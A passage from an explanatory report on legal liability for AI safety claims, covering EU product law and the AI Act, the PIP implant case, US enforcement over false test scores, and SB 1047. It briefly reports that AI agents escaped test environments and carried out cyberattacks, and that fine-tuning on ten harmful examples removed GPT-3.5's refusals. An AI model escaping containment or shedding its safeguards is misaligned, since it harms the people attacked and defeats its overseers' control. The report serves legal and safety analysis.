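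After the share sale, investors who sue over later statements mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which covers annual reports and can also cover websites and interviews. They must show that the speaker intended to deceive them or was reckless. When knowledge is divided among teams, intent or recklessness can be as hard to prove as it was in Forkner's case. The section 302 certificate helps a little, since its second item covers every material statement in the report, including claims about model safety. Section 906 fits less well because its wording focuses on financial condition and results, so prosecutors would have to argue that a false safety claim broke the reporting rules or distorted the financial picture.

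Investors brought 87 securities class actions over allegedly false or misleading statements about AI between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026, according to the economic consultancy CRA (2026). These cases included Section 11 claims more often than other securities class actions did. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) points out that state laws now require safety reports that may differ from what a company tells investors. The company could then face claims under both those laws and securities law.

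An outside evaluator can largely avoid liability under section 11 by refusing, as the rating agencies did, to let the developer name it as an expert. No court appears to have decided whether an AI evaluator counts as an expert under that section. A successful suit would compensate only investors. Someone poisoned by following Assistant A's instructions would have to rely on product liability and negligence law instead.

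## European product law: the manufacturer's declaration and the outside certifier

European product law protects the people a product might injure. Before a company sells a toy, a lift or a breast implant in the European Union, it must sign a statement that the whole product meets the safety rules, including any parts that other firms made. For riskier products, an approved outside body must also certify the product or the way the company makes it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this scheme to some AI systems. From 9 December 2026, a new directive on compensation treats software developers as manufacturers.

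### One declaration for the whole product

The manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which allows it to put the CE mark on the product. The manufacturer is the company that makes a product, or has somebody else make it, and sells it under its own name. A firm that buys every component and adds only its brand is therefore the manufacturer. Its suppliers may give it supporting certificates for their motors or batteries, but the manufacturer takes sole responsibility in the declaration. If a part is faulty, the manufacturer answers to the authorities and then tries to recover its losses from the supplier.

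This settles which company is responsible, but the person who signs for a large manufacturer may know as little about the product as Andy Dunks knew about Horizon.

For many products the manufacturer's own checks are enough. The maker of a riskier product must hire a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved and reported to the European Commission. Most notified bodies are private companies, and the manufacturer usually chooses one and pays its fees.

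### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's design file and quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and handling complaints. The file specified a medical gel, but PIP filled many implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 have had them removed.

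A court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison, but the company was insolvent, so patients sued TÜV. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received her implants in 2008. Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred questions in her case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The EU court also held that the certifier's work is meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when they could claim compensation. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, wrote that this sent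 the question of direct liability "firmly back to the national courts".

German courts had rejected every claim against TÜV before then, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In June 2017 the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim too, because the lower courts had found no warning signs that should have made TÜV look further. But in February 2020, in a health insurer's case, the court held that a certifier that breaches its duties can be liable to patients. It sent the case back to an appeal court in Nuremberg to examine whether TÜV had breached its duties.

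French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013 and awarded 1,700 women €3,000 each as a first payment. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that ruling in 2018. The Paris appeal court then held TÜV liable for the period from September 2006, and the Cour de cassation upheld that finding in May 2023 (*Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more judgments, from 2024, under which the certifier can be liable for failing to make such inspections.

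The strongest evidence against TÜV was in PIP's accounts. From 2002, PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none. PIP did not hide these figures, and TÜV's auditors had access to them. TÜV replied that auditors work from samples. It argued that to spot the shortage, they would have had to separate this gel from seven others that PIP bought from the same supplier, work out how much the implants needed and allow for stock, which they had no reason to do unless they already suspected the gel. TÜV also cited official figures showing that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009.

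These are fair points about how audits normally work, but the auditors had also found recurring problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints. The Paris court was sure that a surprise visit in September 2006 would have exposed the fraud, since PIP hid the industrial gel only for audits. In the case of a Bulgarian distributor, the Cour de cassation went further and held that the missing purchases were themselves a warning sign that could justify a surprise visit, so the appeal court had contradicted itself by starting TÜV's liability only in 2006. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299* (2023), issued the same day, corrected a ruling that had started TÜV's liability too early. An appeal court had blamed TÜV for PIP's use of the CE mark since April 2001, although it had also found that the fraud began at the end of 2002.

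An evaluator who certifies an AI developer's procedures could make a similar comparison. If the developer of Assistant A uses much less computing power to serve its customers than version 4.1 would need, the customers may be getting a compressed copy. This could go unnoticed even if nobody lies, because one team may hold the computing bills and another the specification. Auditors likewise had access to both PIP's purchase records and its production figures but did not compare them.

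TÜV's French subsidiary supplied the auditors for nearly all the inspections. The courts found that these auditors had played down the problems they noted and had recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The subsidiary also managed PIP's commercial relationship with TÜV, including the certifier's fee. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an AI auditor's independence from 0 to 3 according to who controls the auditor. A separate organisation paid by the audited company, as TÜV was, ranks below one that somebody else appoints and pays and that has enforceable rights of access. They say the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms. They also warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance". An independent auditor who never compared gel with implants would also have missed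 PIP's fraud.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. An AI evaluator could make unannounced checks far more often and more cheaply by running part of test T through an ordinary customer's account.

### The provider under the AI Act

The AI Act calls the responsible company the provider. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer.

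Only high-risk systems need a declaration of conformity. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or sorting emergency calls. Others are safety components of products that already need outside certification. A general chatbot like Assistant A usually falls into neither group, so its developer would not have to sign a declaration.

Under Article 16, the provider of a high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, run a quality system, keep documents and logs, and correct faults. It must also assess whether the system complies, under Article 43, and sign the declaration and keep it for ten years, under Article 47. The declaration gives the signer's name and job, but the company is responsible. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators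 do not have to prove that the signer knew the declaration was false, as prosecutors must for the crime of falsely certifying American company accounts. Whether the company acted intentionally or negligently affects the size of the fine.

Most providers of AI on the high-risk list assess their own systems. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body, and their providers can avoid one by fully applying official EU standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedure that already exists for the product.

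*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changes who appoints some certifiers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, becomes responsible for outside assessments of certain high-risk systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw it if the body performs badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly but can no longer choose a more lenient one. This is a clear improvement on PIP's arrangement with TÜV, though it will cover few systems.

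Another company can take over the provider's role. Suppose Company B sells a tool that sorts emergency calls by urgency, and an ambulance service uses it. Under Article 25, the ambulance service would itself become the provider if it

- put its own name on the tool;
- made a substantial modification, roughly a change that Company B's assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the tool's purpose; or
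- took a system that was not high-risk, such as Assistant A, and gave it a high-risk purpose.

Under the last possibility, an ambulance service that instructed Assistant A to rank its calls would have to sign the declaration for the resulting system, even though it had trained nothing.

### Company B fine-tunes another developer's model

Suppose Company B built its tool by fine-tuning the model inside Assistant A, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The original training took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and the fine-tuning took 10²¹. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model, as a rough test, if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The threshold here is 10²⁵ operations, and Company B used 0.01% of that, so the original developer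 remains the only provider of a general-purpose model. If Company B could not find out or estimate the original figure, it would replace it with 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the threshold would be a third of that.

The test is simple and spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In 2023 researchers led by Xiangyu Qi fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it complied with many requests it had previously refused. Company B's training could likewise push the figure above the 1.2% in Assistant A's certificate while using far less computing power than the threshold. If Company B had made a tool for writing advertisements, which is not high-risk, nobody would have to sign a declaration about the altered model.

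Sorting emergency calls is a high-risk use, so Company B is the provider of the finished system and must sign a declaration once the rules apply. It may assess the tool itself. It can measure how well the tool ranks real calls, but it depends on the developer to find out whether its test questions were in the original training data. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, access and help the developer will provide.

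Article 25(2) applies when a new provider takes over a finished system. The European Union's amendment specifies what the first provider must then hand over: enough documentation to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) can now lead to fines. However, the first provider owes none of this help under Article 25(2) if it has said clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which developers can easily do in their terms of use. An ambulance service that ignored those terms would still become the provider and would have very little information to base its declaration on.

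Company B would answer to a national authority and its supplier to the Commission. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but its AI Office supervises a system built on one only if the same company or group made both, or if the system belongs to a very large online platform or search engine. Unless the two authorities share what they know, each may understand only part of the tool, as happened at the FAA with MCAS.

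### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give companies like Company B enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused.

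Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. In it, the developer describes the model, gives the test results and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also has to state what would invalidate that reasoning. The developer attaches any reports by outside evaluators, or explains why it used none. It updates the report when its reasoning has been materially undermined, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models.

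The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers must also supply any examples that matter to understanding the risk, and more random samples if the AI Office asks. Five random samples from test T would have about a 6% chance of including any of Assistant A's twelve harmful answers, so the AI Office would have to ask for several hundred to check the count of twelve with any confidence.

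The Code also asks each developer to divide responsibility for systemic risk among named roles. A board committee might oversee the risk, while senior executives manage it. Another executive, who does not run research or product development, supports and monitors that work, and internal or outside auditors check whether it is adequate. This resembles Thompson's proposal to appoint overseers in advance, but the Code does not require any of them to certify the report personally, the way chief executives must certify their companies' accounts.

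A developer that signs the Code can rely on it to show how it complies with the Act, but the Commission may still find a violation. The 2026 amendment states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although official standards for high-risk systems do.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

| Duties under the AI Act | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | Since 2 February 2025; since 2 December 2026 for the new bans on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
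| Providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring or emergency calls | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products that need outside certification | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The postponed rules include the declaration of conformity, the transfer of the provider's role and the duty to help a new provider. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The amendment does not pause the obligations of developers of general-purpose models.

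High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Company B would therefore benefit from launching its tool in November 2027 and changing it as little as possible, even if an update would make it safer. Tools for public authorities, which would include many ambulance services, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Who compensates the injured

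The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is meant to compensate injured people, which none of the rules above does. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

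Suppose Company B's tool marks a heart attack as a minor complaint and the caller dies because the ambulance comes late. Company B is strictly liable to the family if they can show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the death. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The family can also sue the developer of the original model, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the tool defective. Where both companies are liable, each owes the family the full amount. If a court awarded €600,000 and Company B was bankrupt, the developer would have to pay it all. If Company B was solvent, whichever company paid could try to recover a share from the other, though a small software firm's contract with the manufacturer that uses its component may exempt it from contributing. Joint liability would not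 have given PIP's patients a claim against TÜV, because a certifier is not a manufacturer. Patients still have to prove that a certifier was at fault.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer too. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, it can avoid liability if the damage came from a part that the modification did not affect. That defence is much harder to apply to a fine-tuned model than to a lorry fitted with a new crane, because training on emergency calls can also change how the model handles everything else. The directive has no one-third test either. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a court asks whether the change went beyond what the original manufacturer had foreseen and made the product more dangerous.

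The law also helps victims prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can presume the same if the victim shows that a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Subpostmasters who had to challenge Horizon without Fujitsu's error logs were in a far worse position. An AI developer that keeps no evaluation records may struggle to rebut the presumption.

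The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to rely on another law. It also excludes information. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

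If Assistant A told someone how to mix a poison and a person drank it, the developer would probably cite that case. The victim could answer that the developer had trained the software to refuse such requests and the software failed to refuse, which looks more like a defect than a misprint. No EU ruling settles the question. The developer's certificate could help either side, since it gives the public reason to expect a safe assistant but also discloses that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests.

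## Companies penalised for false test scores

American authorities can penalise a company for a false test score even if the product injured nobody. In 2024 and 2025 they acted against MORSECORP, a defence contractor, and three sellers of AI products: Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces Technologies. MORSECORP scored its own cybersecurity, and Workado took its figure from students. A government laboratory's results contradicted IntelliVision's claims, and Pieces devised its own measure. All four companies settled, so no court decided whether the claims were false.

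### MORSECORP's score of 104

MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts, worked for the US Army and Air Force. Its contracts required it to follow 110 cybersecurity rules from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A contractor grades itself by starting from 110 points and subtracting up to five for each rule it has not put into practice, so the score can be as low as −203.

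In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. MORSECORP also admitted that for more than four years it had let another firm host its email without making sure that the firm met the required security standards.

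The government relied on the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly asks it for money on false grounds. The government alleged that MORSECORP knew it was breaking the security terms of its contracts when it asked to be paid under them. "Knowingly" has a broader meaning here than in the crime of falsely certifying company accounts, because it includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, though not honest mistakes. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into MORSECORP's network.

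The facts MORSECORP admitted do not include anyone knowing in January 2021 that its score of 104 was wrong. Its position was much weaker after July 2022, when it had the consultant's figure but left the old one in place. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as the first settlement under the Act based on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its score. The developer of Assistant A would have a similar problem if its data team discovered in March that test T had leaked into the training data and the company was still quoting the 1.2% figure to government buyers the following winter.

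The government found out from an employee. Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley (2025). The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, and the complaint stays sealed at first while the government investigates. The person can keep part of the money, between 15% and 30% according to Berich's lawyers, the Whistleblower Law Collaborative. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* adds that he accused senior executives of knowing about a "chronic failure" to comply, but no court tested the allegation.

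Such a reward gives people with first-hand knowledge a reason to report it when their managers will not. The Fujitsu engineers who knew about Horizon's faults had no such incentive. But the Act protects only the government's money, and it depends on an employee recognising that a statement is false. The Boeing engineer who did not think repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue would have had no reason to sue.

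### The affirming official and the software form

In November 2025 the Defense Department began adding the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification to its contracts as a requirement. Each contractor must name an affirming official, a senior person who is responsible for compliance and has the authority to vouch for it. That person signs an affirmation of compliance when the company completes an assessment, and again every year. Companies that handle less sensitive information assess themselves, while many that handle more sensitive information must hire an accredited outside assessor every three years.

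The official affirms that the company has met the requirements and will continue to meet them. The affirmation does not include the words "to their knowledge", which protect executives who certify company accounts. A false affirmation can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, though the government would have to prove at least recklessness. An official who knows little about the company's network would be wise to collect supporting certificates from the people who run it.

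Yearly signing might have made a difference at MORSECORP. If an official had signed every January, the January 2023 signature would have come six months after the consultant's report. The company would then have had to correct the score or have the official sign a statement it had good reason to think was false.

Software makers were also required to sign a similar certification, but the requirement lasted a much shorter time. In March 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a form for companies that sold software to federal agencies to certify that they had developed it securely. They stated, for example, that they had protected the computers on which they built the software and kept track of where its code came from. The chief executive or an employee with the power to bind the company signed the form.

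In January 2025 President Biden ordered the agency to start checking these certificates. President Trump cancelled the checks in June, before anyone could tell whether they worked. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, withdrew the general requirement and left each agency to decide whether to ask for the form. The office considered the process burdensome and thought it had put paperwork ahead of security. The criticism is partly fair, since signers described how they had made the software but did not have to report how well it resisted attack. However, the form was always likely to become paperwork because nobody checked what the signers said.

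### Workado's borrowed 98%

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought the other federal cases. Workado, an Arizona company, sold an "AI Content Detector" for $49 a month and advertised that the tool could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

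According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built or trained the model, and had not tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They named it RoBERTa-academic-detector and trained it on equal numbers of research abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT, but Workado promised that it would also recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

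The students appear to have done nothing wrong. They tested the model on data they had not used in training, and published separate results for academic text, other text and a mixture. Workado took the result for academic text and advertised it to marketers. On other text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of AI-written passages. Workado applied a figure that was true of research abstracts to other kinds of text, which is the kind of mismatch Reynolds warns about.

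The FTC made a mistake of its own when it announced the case in April 2025. It gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official called it "no better than a coin toss". But accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly, and the 53.2% covers only the texts by AI. If both figures come from the same test, and people wrote half of its texts, accuracy is the average of the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts cleared:

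74.5% = (53.2% + *x*) / 2, so *x* = 95.8%

On those assumptions, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 4% of human writers, whereas a coin toss would flag half. That difference matters to a student whose professor suspects cheating. Workado's claim was still badly wrong, but the authority that punishes companies for false scores can also misreport a score.

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes it, so the FTC can win by showing that the company lacked evidence, without proving that anybody knew the claim was false. The students' results made this an easy case because Workado could have read them online.

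The FTC approved the final order in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It must also file compliance reports for four years and email its customers. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* quotes the required email: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." The FTC recorded in the order that Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The company paid nothing, but each later violation could cost it up to $53,088.

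The order also requires Workado to have good evidence each time it repeats a claim, and that evidence must be recent enough by the standards of the field. CyberScoop takes this to mean that the company must rerun its tests every time. That seems too strict, but a test against the chatbots of 2023 would hardly support an advertisement in 2026.

### IntelliVision and the meaning of "bias"

IntelliVision, a Californian company, developed face-recognition software and sold it to manufacturers. Its parent company used the software in home security systems that customers unlock with their faces. From 2018 to 2024, IntelliVision advertised on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias". It told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

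IntelliVision submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST published the results online. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* relies heavily on those results. The algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, they were not among the best 100 on one measure, how often the software failed to match two pictures of the same person.

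The company had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and made many altered copies of them by computer. The people who prepared the training data could have corrected this claim if whoever wrote the website had asked them. The FTC further alleged that IntelliVision had too little evidence for its promise that a photo or video could not fool the software.

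In December 2024 all five FTC commissioners voted for the settlement with IntelliVision, under which the company paid nothing. The FTC's order prohibits false claims about the software's accuracy and about how it performs for different groups. The final version requires the company to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about either again.

Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who now chairs the agency, explained why he supported the charge about bias in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He declined to define "bias". He thought that unequal error rates were not necessarily the best test of it, and that other people might look at the developers' intentions or at how carefully they had worked. But IntelliVision had not told its customers which meaning it intended, so he thought it needed evidence for every meaning that a reasonable customer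 might give its claim. One of those meanings was equal error rates, which the software did not have.

"Safe" has at least as many meanings as "biased". If Assistant A's developer advertised the model as safe, on Ferguson's reasoning it would need to show that the model was safe in each sense that customers might reasonably understand. A claim that the model "complied with 1.2% of the requests in test T" would be much easier to defend. Ferguson's approach to advertising therefore gives companies a reason to prefer exact figures, whereas securities law gives them some reason to prefer vague praise.

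### Pieces and the rate of severe errors

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' condition and treatment for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's announcement of a settlement with the company (2024). The Attorney General concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals.

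This case has the weakest public evidence of the four. The Attorney General's announcement contains neither a competing error rate nor an explanation of how investigators reached their conclusion. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its rate was accurate (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). It complained that the announcement misrepresented the agreement, which it said dealt only with how the company reported hallucinations and did not mention safety. It also pointed out that the industry had no common scale for the severity of errors in such summaries.

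The last point is fair, but it also explains why the figure could mislead people. A company that decides which errors are severe has a lot of control over how many it finds. Readers can also easily miss the word "severe". The HIPAA Journal called the figure the product's "error rate", and Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, called it a "hallucination error rate". A doctor who overlooked the word might think that the summaries almost never contained mistakes.

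It is also unclear from these accounts what Pieces was counting. If a summary had 20 sentences, one severe error in 100,000 sentences would mean about one in every 5,000 summaries, which is a worse record than one in 100,000 summaries.

Such a low rate is hard to establish. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no severe errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, this chance falls to 5% only once *n* reaches about 300,000. To claim the rate with 95% confidence, Pieces would therefore have needed qualified people to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. If they had found one, they would have had to check more.

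Texas acted under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024). But the state accepted an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that needs a court's approval (Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Voluntary Compliance*), and Pieces paid no penalty. For five years, Pieces must either explain what any advertised measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to support the claim, according to the law firm Quarles. It must also tell customers about the product's training data, intended uses and known limits. Pieces said the state could release it from the promise after a year.

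The requirement to explain the measure probably helps hospitals more than a fine would have. Once they know what counts as severe and who did the checking, they can judge the figure themselves or repeat the measurement on a few thousand of their own summaries.

### Penalties without a named culprit

| Company | Who built the system | Who measured it | Law | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | The company, with an outside email host | The company, then a consultant | False Claims Act | $4.6 million |
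| Workado | Students in Norway | The students | Federal Trade Commission Act | Order, no payment |
| IntelliVision | The company | NIST | Federal Trade Commission Act | Order, no payment |
| Pieces | The company | The company, on its own scale | Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Five-year promise, no payment |

In each case the authority dealt with the company and did not publicly establish which employee got the figure wrong. Workado could not pass the blame to the students who built its detector. European product law similarly holds a firm responsible when it puts its own name on somebody else's product.

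The FTC can act without proving that anybody knew a claim was false, which makes enforcement far simpler than the prosecution of Mark Forkner at Boeing. But companies tend to pay less for violations that are easier to prove. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of obtaining refunds through the courts. A company willing to take the risk can therefore advertise an invented figure and stop only when the FTC notices.

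Companies can owe much larger sums under the False Claims Act, but at a trial the government has to prove knowledge or recklessness. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could not prove this by adding together what different employees innocently knew. Suppose an AI developer's data team knew that test T had leaked but did not know that anyone was quoting the result, while the sales team quoted it to a federal agency in good faith. Under that ruling, the company might escape liability unless somebody had ignored an obvious warning. A supporting certificate from the data team would help the government, because whoever received it could not easily claim ignorance.

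### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has since turned to the largest AI developers. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies since that summer over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

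Two weeks later the agency sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

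Public reports do not identify any test score or safety claim that the FTC believes to be false. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare the companies' promises with their internal records, as it did with IntelliVision's training data. If it finds a mismatch, the precedents suggest an order against unsupported claims, with fines only if a company breaks it.

On 14 October, eight states, including Iowa and Arizona, sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa accused ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to commit suicide. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving them. These cases are more about how ChatGPT affected its users and how OpenAI described it than about any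 published figure. Some states also have newer laws against false statements about catastrophic risks from AI.

Florida had sued in June, and its case bears more directly on testing. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week in 2024, when the work needed months, to launch it a day before Google released a rival. If a court accepted that argument, a developer could be liable for telling the public that a model was safe after too little testing, even if every score it published was correct.

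Florida also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses him and the company of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside OpenAI. To hold Altman personally liable, the state will probably have to prove what he himself knew or did.

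## What frontier AI developers and their outside evaluators certify

No American law required Sam Altman to sign anything about the testing of GPT-4o, so Florida will have to find other evidence of what he knew. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring a senior executive to sign for each of the most powerful AI models, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York have since banned false statements about catastrophic risks, but neither state names anyone who must vouch for a safety report. Most of what outside evaluators do for American developers is voluntary, and the two sides negotiate the terms.

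### The officer's signature in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. It applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the first version of the bill required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, and to certify that decision under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule this out had to adopt safeguards, and its chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign an annual certificate of compliance.

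Wiener softened the bill in August 2024. Calvin, who worked for one of the groups that sponsored the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments removed the penalty of perjury and renamed the certificates "statements of compliance".

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still required an officer to sign a statement assessing what critical harms the model might cause and how likely the company's safety protocol was to fail. The statement also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the documents the officer had read, the tests that supported the statement and the contact details of any outsiders the officer had relied on. Andy Dunks of Fujitsu did not have to disclose anything like this when he certified Horizon.

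The first statement was due within 30 days after the model went into use, and later ones were due once a year. Yearly statements are infrequent for products whose instructions can change twice in a week. From 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents also had to examine the company's compliance every year, and the lead auditor had to sign the report. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important risked civil penalties.

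For a first violation, developers could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for later ones up to 30%. If that computing power cost $200 million, the first penalty could reach $20 million. But the August amendments limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If an officer signed a false statement that caused neither, the state would have had to rely on existing laws against giving false documents to public agencies.

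### For and against the penalty of perjury

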